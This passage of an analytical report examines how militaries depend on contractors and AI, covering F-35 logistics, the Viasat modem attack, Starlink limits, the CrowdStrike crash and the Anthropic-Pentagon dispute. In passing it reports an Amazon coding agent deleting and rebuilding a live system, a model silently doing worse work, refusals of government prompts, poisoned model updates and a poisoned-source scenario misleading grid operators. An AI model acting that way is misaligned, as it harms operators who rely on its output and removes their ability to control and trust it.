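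Lieutenant General Chris Bogdan, who then ran the F-35 programme, called ALIS "the brains and blood of operating this weapons system", according to the watchdog group POGO in *F-35 Chief*. By April 2016 he was saying that the aircraft could fly for at least 30 days without ALIS, because it runs on computers on the ground and does nothing essential to combat (Fortune, 2016). GAO's auditors were unconvinced, and worried that ALIS had no backup and that losing one server to a power cut or sabotage could cripple the fleet (Defense News, 2016).

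Both could be right. A squadron's server can store about 30 days of records before it has to reconnect, and mechanics can track their work offline until then. That helps if the connection breaks, but a squadron whose own server failed would be worse off. Stored data also doesn't supply new parts. The 30-day figure seems to be the programme's estimate, not the result of a wartime test.

ALIS has also given squadrons wrong information. At all five places GAO visited for its March 2020 report *F-35 Sustainment*, users said that electronic parts records were often incorrect, corrupt or missing. The report describes how ALIS then signalled that an aircraft should stay on the ground when staff knew its parts were safe, and some squadron leaders flew anyway. Of the four links, ALIS lacked authority over the aircraft, because a commander could overrule it. But commanders who get used to false warnings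 may also ignore a true one.

The F-35 has a poor readiness record even when every supplier cooperates. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 but only 44 percent in fiscal 2025. The share of time they could fly all of their missions fell from 38 to 25 percent. If all of the roughly 800 American aircraft had been with their units in 2025, about 350 would have been usable on an average day, and about 200 of those could have flown every mission.

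Delayed software caused some of the latest decline, because the programme accepted new aircraft that could not fly missions until it arrived. Corrosion and parts shortages caused much of the rest. The Pentagon has no complete record of how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are, and contractors' procedures let their staff move government-owned parts. A force in this position would struggle to keep its aircraft flying from its own stocks because it would first have to locate the parts.

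Programme officials hope to raise the first figure to 80 percent by 2030, at an extra cost of about $13.7 billion, but they expect readiness to get worse before it improves.

### The "kill switch"

In early March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and European newspapers asked whether Washington could switch off its allies' F-35s. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said there was "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence ministry said that outsiders could not block the aircraft electronically and Switzerland did not need anyone's consent to use it in self-defence. Lockheed Martin referred journalists to both statements.

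On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said "There is no kill switch" in a statement that appears under that title on the manufacturer's site. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the office was trying to reassure buyers after two allies said they were reconsidering their fighter plans.

These sources all had reasons to calm the public, and a buyer that cannot inspect all the aircraft's software cannot check the claim itself. Still, a hidden switch would be a strange risk for the United States to take, because an enemy who found it could use it against American aircraft too, and its discovery would ruin exports.

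Slow decline is a better-supported worry than an off switch. TWZ found no evidence of such a switch but argues that Washington does not need one, because a fleet cut off from American parts and data would soon start to become unusable. Many electronic units are sealed, and foreign operators have to send them to approved facilities for repair. Fortune (2025) reports a similar view, that late updates alone could make a whole fleet inoperable. Lockheed Martin replied that it delivers all the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain the aircraft.

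Nobody knows how quickly an F-35 fleet would decline without support, because no country has lost support after putting one into service. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019, before the Turkish air force had taken delivery. An older case suggests that decline can be slow. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, lost American support, and still kept some flying for decades with salvaged and smuggled parts. In TWZ's view, smuggling would work much less well for the F-35, whose parts are more complex and more tightly controlled.

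Israel has negotiated more independence than any other buyer. It can operate its F-35s outside ALIS, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram mission data and was refused in 2009, according to the analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said an operator could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning that it could install software without the maker's approval. The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) argues that cryptography and the need for continued support strictly limit this. Even a successful jailbreak would not supply spare parts, such as canopies.

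A failure at the contractor could have some of the same effects as a deliberate cut-off by Washington, which has been the focus of the debate. If Lockheed Martin lost control of an AI system that allocated parts, deliveries to squadrons would be late or missing, but the squadrons could carry on for a time with what they had. A bad software update would be more dangerous, since crews would install it themselves.

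### Who is allowed to repair it

Troops can do a missing contractor's repairs only if they have the necessary manuals, drawings and diagnostic software. Under American procurement law, the government usually has broad rights to data it needs for maintenance, but not to detailed manufacturing data. Even when the government has the right to use data, the contract must require the contractor to deliver it, and early F-35 contracts left much of it out.

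GAO warned about this in 2014 and advised the Pentagon to work out which technical data it owned and which it still needed. The Pentagon agreed, but by June 2026 it had not fully done so. Programme officials told GAO that high prices and slow negotiations with suppliers had kept many repair projects from starting. Maintainers cannot repair some serious corrosion on the F-35 without contractor support because they lack the technical data.

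Congress came close to changing the general rule in 2025. In July, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy introduced the Warrior Right to Repair Act, which would have required contractors to give the armed forces fair access to repair materials. Both chambers then put repair provisions in their drafts of the annual defence act for fiscal 2026. Industry groups objected that companies would invest less in new technology if they had to hand over their intellectual property. Negotiators dropped the provisions from the final text in December, so troops entered 2026 with no general right to repair.

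The Army can still negotiate access contract by contract, as the defence secretary told it to in April 2025. Negotiating helps most with new equipment, because a company that has already sold an aircraft has little reason to sell its data cheaply. Repair rights are also a better fallback for hardware than for software. A mechanic with the right drawings could mend a corroded panel, but correcting a software fault would require the source code and a way to get the corrected version accepted.

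### The attack on Viasat's modems

Satellite links can stop working with much less warning. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to Viasat's KA-SAT satellite. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

According to Viasat, the hackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and moved to the part of the network that staff used to manage the modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. This overwrote data in the modems' memory, so they could no longer connect. The satellite was unharmed. Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems to distributors, and no software fix could speed up that work.

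The damage spread well beyond the war zone. In Germany, the wind turbine manufacturer Enercon lost remote access to about 5,800 turbines, although they kept generating electricity.

The attack's military effect is less certain. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "really huge loss in communications". He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood the remark. He said the army mainly used landlines, with the satellite as a backup, so the attack had not done much harm to its communications.

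The modems executed the commands because the commands came from an authorized source, so an AI system that managed the network could control the modems in the same way.

### Starlink over Ukraine

Ukraine soon came to rely on Starlink, a network of thousands of low-orbit satellites owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk's control over its coverage became an issue within months. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a request to extend it.

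In July 2025, Reuters cited three people familiar with the order as saying that Elon Musk had told staff in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, including part of the Kherson region. Reuters reported that at least a hundred terminals went offline, drones lost their links, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. Ukraine still recaptured the city of Kherson in November 2022.

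On 24 July 2025 the whole Starlink network failed for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed internal software services that run the core of the network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had flown combat missions without their usual video feeds. Nobody had attacked the network or chosen to refuse service. Of the events described here, this one most resembles what an AI failure at a supplier might look like, though engineers regained control the same night.

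The latest dispute concerns Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments. In mid-October 2026, terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026) describes drones that stopped in mid-flight and fell. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist, said the armed forces received no warning, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

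The speed limit was low enough to hurt air defence. An ordinary Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses, flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor that must stay below 160 to keep its link cannot catch one from behind.

Two American officials and a Western one said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits. A senior US official said the president had made no such request, but the White House did not answer when asked whether someone else there had. The Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Reed Helps Lead Bipartisan Push for DOD IG Investigation* (2026) reports that a group of senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The inspector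 general declined, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Pentagon watchdog refuses bipartisan Senate request to probe Ukraine Starlink outages* (2026).

Service returned on 24 October, but nobody took responsibility. President Volodymyr Zelenskiy said that by mid-November the limit was back along the whole front line (The Straits Times, *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine*, 2026).

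If the officials are right, this was a government's refusal and not a loss of control. But Ukrainian units could not tell from their terminals whether a politician, a company or a faulty program had imposed the limit, and their government was still asking weeks later. The limit applied to only one military customer, as did Microsoft's cut-off of the Israeli unit, so a similar limit imposed by faulty software would also look deliberate.

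### One file, 8.5 million computers

Satellite operators can reach every terminal because they run the network. Companies that update software on their customers' machines can have a similar reach. The American firm CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the innermost part of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file describing new signs of attack. The file made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, so the software read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

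CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, which Microsoft put at less than one percent of all Windows machines. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft. Delta Air Lines, a member of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

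Many customers had set their systems to install new versions of the security software only after a delay, but CrowdStrike sent files like this one to everyone at once, whatever the setting. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because the checker contained an error. Recovery was slow because a crashed computer could not download the correction, so staff often had to restart machines one by one and delete the file by hand.

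### What the safeguards do when the developer is at fault

Four common safeguards protect customers from bad updates, but most of them work best against outsiders. They protect less well if an AI system wrote the faulty code or if something has corrupted the build system (the computers that turn source code into a finished program).

| Safeguard | How it works | If the developer's AI-written code or build system is at fault |
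|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | The developer adds a cryptographic signature, and the device rejects files without a valid one | No protection, because the developer signs the bad update like any other |
| Staged release | A few machines get the update first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong | Limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, if the faulty system does not also control the stages |
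| Offline testing | The customer tries the update on an isolated copy | Catches faults that the tests trigger, but may miss those that appear later or only in combat |
| Air gap | The system has no connection to outside networks | Blocks remote commands, but staff carry the bad update in themselves |

A staged release would have greatly limited the damage in July 2024. If CrowdStrike had started with one percent of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped the release there. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

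Faults that take longer to appear are harder to stop. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had corrupted the build system at SolarWinds, a company whose software manages other organisations' networks. SolarWinds signed the compromised software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, long enough to outlast a short trial. An accidental coding error might also get through a short trial if only a certain date or a rare input triggers it.

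An air gap gives little protection against a file that staff trust. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have reached them on USB drives. An air gap also delays security fixes, so a military system may stay open to known attacks for months.

Testing by the developer is a weak safeguard if the same AI model writes both the code and the tests, because the same mistaken assumption can appear in both. Customers get more independent protection by writing their own tests and deciding when to install updates. To detect a corrupted build system, they can have a second team compile the same source code on separate computers and compare the two programs. This check requires the source code, which weapons buyers often do not have, and it would not reveal a mistake in that code.

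Keeping the previous version ready to reinstall protects against more kinds of fault than any of these measures, provided that staff can reinstall it without the supplier's network. An F-35 squadron could in principle return to an older mission data file between flights, but a drone that has lost its satellite link can use only the software and radios already on board.

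## Who controls a commercial AI model that runs inside military systems?

No single party controls a commercial AI model that runs inside military systems. The company that trains the model shapes its behaviour, a contractor builds it into a platform, and the military decides whether to install it and what to use it for. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought in two courts over whether the company could interfere with military operations. The evidence suggests that Anthropic could not access or change a copy of Claude already running on a classified network, but had great influence over the next version.

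### A civilian model inside Maven

US forces use the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform, in many of their targeting operations. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 with Google as its main industry partner. Google left a year later, after thousands of its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over the contract. Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies help turn the platform's data into recommendations. US forces have used Maven for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

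Claude inside Maven is hard to classify as military or civilian AI. The military operates it, but if Claude recommended the wrong target because of something it had learned in training, the mistake would have begun at a civilian company, perhaps months earlier. Who could have corrected the mistake depends on which part of the system caused it.

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to input. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. Prompts are the instructions and data that the model receives. Access is the ability to use the model.

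| Part | Ordinary commercial service | Claude on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic trains the model and can replace it | Anthropic trains the model but cannot alter a delivered copy, and the military tests and approves any replacement |
| Filters | Anthropic can detect uses it considers harmful and sometimes block them | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything |
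| Prompts | Customers write them, and Anthropic's filters can check them | The military and its contractors write them, and Anthropic cannot see them |
| Access | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic cannot shut the model down |

The last column describes Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers. The column is based on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies on sworn statements by Anthropic executives that the government did not rebut.

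Even without a filter, a model can refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic then worked with the government and its suppliers to fix the problem. An appeals court later noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

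### The contract limits and the ultimatum

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time, and cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

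That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected to a private company making these decisions at all, and later accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

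In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its limits on military use. Anthropic refused on 26 February. It had already offered to help the military move to another supplier.

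On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

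Negotiations continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, told Amodei by email: "we are very close here".

### Could the company interfere with an operation?

Michael's four-page memo was the Pentagon's whole written case. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines.

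Michael's fear had some basis, since an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had expected in December that the military would call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. If Michael's account is right, the contract could have delayed an operation even though Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off.

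Anthropic answered that it could not see, alter or shut down a model on the military's systems. It told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A delivered model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the military and its cloud providers test before deploying it.

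The government gradually dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and they wrote that real-time access "is not [the Department of War's] true concern".

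The change makes the original memo look weak, but it is reasonable to worry about a bad update. Military testers give each new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. The government gave the San Francisco court no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw, though they might, as tests of any software update might.

Every AI supplier poses this risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic. The lawsuits concerned deliberate sabotage, but a company that had lost control of its training process could also deliver a flawed model without knowing it.

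### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers more, including the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

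In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond first. She wrote that Section 3252 was meant to counter covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

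The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that reviews exclusions under the 2018 law, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On this reading, an honest supplier that restricts its product can be a supply-chain risk. In response to the point about the kill switch, the majority said that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training, and that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

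Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

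The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so both rulings can stand, and the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. The courts also disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model already in military use, and the D.C. Circuit based its answer on future versions.

Outside opinion divides along similar lines. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling confuses open licensing terms with hostile acts. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer has a point, because commanders need to know beforehand whether they may use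 a tool. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by choosing another supplier, as Anthropic had proposed.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. A few days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

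### What removing Claude showed about dependence

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had not fully done so before the order.

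Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same announcement, required it to keep serving the military for up to six months. The military was in the middle of a conflict with Iran and evidently could not stop using Claude immediately.

The 180 days ran out at the start of September, but it is not publicly known whether or when the military finished removing Claude. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They also say the military is struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems, but the two news reports they link to for this are from March. In one, by Reuters, military users said dropping Claude was not so easy. There is therefore good evidence that removal was difficult in the first few weeks, but little evidence of difficulty after that.

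The lawsuits make the delay harder to interpret. Some offices may have kept Claude because they could not replace it, and others because they were waiting for the courts. Lin's injunction suspended the designation under section 3252 from late March, but the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force. Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic lost its contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled them, while the government argued before Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended.

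Contractors had trouble too. Their trade associations told Lin of "workflows thrown into disarray" and said some members did not know which rules applied if they had used Anthropic's technology to make their products. But one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, so replacement was possible for at least some work.

Installing a new model would probably take less time than moving existing tasks to it and retesting them. Suppose the military had built Claude into 120 tasks, and a team needed two weeks to move and retest each one. Eight teams would need 30 weeks, about a month longer than the order allowed.

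OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic, and Toh and Mullins cite reports that the military now uses OpenAI's models more widely. They also link to a report of a classified deal with Google in April, eight years after Google left Project Maven. That same month, despite the break, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

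### Does the military rent what it cannot oversee?

Toh and Mullins argue that the military mostly rents access to commercial AI, so it can do little to control or oversee the models, algorithms and data that guide its decisions. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise and own more of the data systems the models learn from.

The court record contradicts part of this. On a classified network, the military has a fixed copy of Claude, hides its prompts from Anthropic and decides when to install a new version. A commercial subscriber has none of these protections. The description fits Maven better, because Palantir owns the platform through which troops use the models.

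The Pentagon's own lawyers argued that AI is so opaque that a new version could contain flaws that are hard to detect, which supports Toh and Mullins on oversight. Military testers can measure how a model responds to the prompts they choose, but they cannot fully explain its behavior and may not be able to repair it. Trope (2026) writes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon needs intellectual-property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade AI systems without their help. A military that lacks those rights has to wait for the supplier, as with the F-35's technical data.

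The Pentagon has responded by signing up several AI companies and insisting that it be able to put their models to "any lawful use". Michael has said that one private company cannot control the military's rules and policies, and Toh and Mullins accept that the newer deals seem to give the Pentagon more say over how it uses the models.

Having several suppliers helps if one refuses service or delivers a bad model, provided staff have already tested another model on the same task. It helps less if the fault is in the platform. Every model in Maven reaches its users through Palantir's software, so a failure there could affect them all, as with the shared layer in Cloud One. Toh and Mullins also link to a report about a Navy cloud system that cannot leave Microsoft's platform without a rebuild. The Pentagon's contracts with other cloud companies are of little immediate use for that system.

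The "any lawful use" clause settles who decides how a model is used, which helps commanders plan, but it does not make the model more reliable. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "failure modes". If he was right about autonomous weapons, deleting Anthropic's limit on them would remove a warning and leave Claude just as unreliable. The Pentagon could reply that it should judge from its own tests whether a weapon is fit to use, which is reasonable if the tests are good enough. But if Henderson is right about the pressure on Anthropic's replacements, other suppliers may be slower to volunteer that their models are not ready for a particular use.

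### A contract binds the company

A contract can commit a company to allow every lawful use, but the model may still refuse some of them, as Claude did at the CDC. Staff at least notice a refusal and can switch to another tool. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without indicating it. If a model did this inside Maven, analysts could receive poorer intelligence and have no reason to switch, even while the supplier kept to its contract.

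A performance warranty might get the Pentagon its money back later, but to catch poor performance in time, military staff would have to keep comparing the model's work with that of people or other models after installing it. These checks would take up some of the time the model was supposed to save. Tests done before installation are a poor substitute if the model performs better on them than on the job.

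## How much of civilian power, cloud and shipping do AI systems already run?

AI systems on power grids mostly advise human operators. Some AI systems at cloud companies can change live services themselves. Some ports are heavily automated, but much of that automation follows fixed rules. There is no publicly known case in which a civilian AI system escaped its operators' control and impaired a military force.

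The words "uses AI" can describe very different amounts of authority.

| Authority | What the AI system does | How its mistake reaches the service |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Forecasts, ranks or recommends | A person acts on it |
| Acts within limits | Takes actions from a range that people have set | Directly, but only as far as the limits allow |
| Acts and changes settings | Takes actions and alters configurations or permissions | Directly, and it may remove the limits |

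Suppose a utility lets software charge and discharge a battery within a limit that keeps it at least 20 percent full. If the software could also lower that limit to zero, a single error could leave the battery empty when a blackout began.

### Power grids

ERCOT runs the grid that meets about 90 percent of Texas's electricity demand and serves many of the military bases that lost power in the 2021 winter storm. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasts already in use. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can cut their use at short notice. Both advise staff, who view the forecasts up to a week ahead in a web tool and use them to spot problems.

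ERCOT was also developing a tool to catch errors in market prices, some of which could go unnoticed for more than six months under its existing method. ERCOT listed real-time advice to operators, such as when to cut off customers in an emergency, only as a possible future use. Adoption had been slow partly because people could not see how the models reached their conclusions. Few of ERCOT's staff had the training to build such tools, and security standards limited its use of cloud computing.

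California ISO, the state's grid operator, has gone a little further with language models. In 2025 it began a pilot to help its staff coordinate requests to take grid equipment out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, presents the pilot as part of modernising the control centre. The supplier held sessions with more than 200 of the operator's staff and trained its models on past outages and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The system still only advises staff, but bad advice could lead them to take a line out of service on the wrong day. A US national laboratory has designed another advisory system for control rooms, eGridGPT, which Kroposki (2025) presented to engineers in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*.

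Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University describes a much larger role for AI in his HSToday column, *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, writing that utilities' models already decide how to route power across thousands of substations. Bailey names no utility that does this, and ERCOT's account of its own practice is better evidence, at least for Texas in August 2025. That account is more than a year old, and practice may have changed since.

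AI may have more authority in small devices than in control rooms. In December 2025, cyber agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and Australia's ACSC, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It explains that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that act within limits to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. The guidance lists established and potential uses together, so it does not show how common these controllers are.

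CISA and ASD's ACSC say that utilities run language models mostly on their business networks. They advise that the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", but this advice is not binding. Little of this evidence covers local utilities such as the cooperative that owns Fort Stewart's power lines. A small utility may use less AI than ERCOT does, or it may have bought some as part of a vendor's product.

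### Clouds

Amazon has given AI agents enough authority to interrupt a live service. The Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, fix a problem in December 2025, and that it chose to delete and rebuild a system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to approve their changes. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* reports that a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

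Amazon blames "user error" for the December interruption. It says someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions attached to an account, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder reports that the region was in mainland China and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

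Amazon's replies about the second outage are harder to reconcile. It called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, it also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Something may have failed elsewhere in Amazon.

Even if Amazon's explanation of the December outage is right, a military customer could still worry, because a misconfigured role can give an AI system authority that nobody meant it to have. A person with the same role could also have deleted the system, but might have hesitated. Amazon has since required a second engineer to review access to live systems, which is a sensible remedy whichever account is correct. The case shows an AI system with the authority to interrupt a service, but not a loss of control, because neither side describes engineers who tried to stop Kiro and failed.

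A much larger Amazon outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Clouds are too big for people to run by hand, so companies have long let ordinary programs change settings without human approval. If a company replaces one of those programs with an AI system, the AI system may inherit all of the program's permissions.

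AI also affects clouds through the code it writes. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, reports that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a tool that imitates Amazon's cloud on a developer's own computer. The emulator is not part of the live cloud, so a mistake in it would mostly mislead developers. But The Stack reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that agents write about half its code. If people release that code without reading it closely, the agents have considerable influence over the cloud service even without permission to access it.

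### Ports and ships

Shipping is hard to place on the scale because so much of its automation is not AI. At APM Terminals' Maasvlakte II site in Rotterdam, driverless vehicles carry containers to automated stacking cranes, while people operate the quay cranes remotely. The automated machines mostly follow rules that engineers wrote. An AI system that decided which container to move next would direct work across the whole yard, even if it never controlled a crane.

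The U.S. dockworkers' contract, which runs until 2030, bars fully automated equipment at East and Gulf Coast container terminals, including those in Jacksonville and Charleston. A brigade's tanks depend little on automated cranes, because drivers take them up the ramp of a roll-on/roll-off ship. Containers of ammunition and spare parts depend on these cranes more, especially at European ports.

At sea, routing software uses weather forecasts to recommend a course that saves fuel or avoids storms, but the captain decides which course to take. The international convention on safety at sea forbids shipowners from preventing the captain from making any decision that safety requires. Ashore, carriers use software to plan port calls and assign cargo, but they seem to publish little about which decisions it can make without a planner's approval. Those decisions matter more than the ship's course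 to a brigade waiting for its cargo, because a ship can sail safely without loading it.

### When advice becomes control

An AI system's effective authority can differ from its official authority. The survey *SoK* illustrates this with an invented case in which a power transmission company installs an AI assistant that draws on manuals, old incident reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which makes the mistake harder to find.

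Formally, the assistant only advised. The operator could have refused its advice at any point, but would have needed time and a second source of information to see why. An outdated manual could have the same effect without an attacker.

Besides misplaced trust and the speed of the system, *SoK* says people can lose effective authority when a system follows its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose, or pursues a different goal when conditions change. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* argues that staff often lose authority gradually, as they get used to a tool's recommendations and stop questioning them. That is plausible, but the article names no utility where it has happened.

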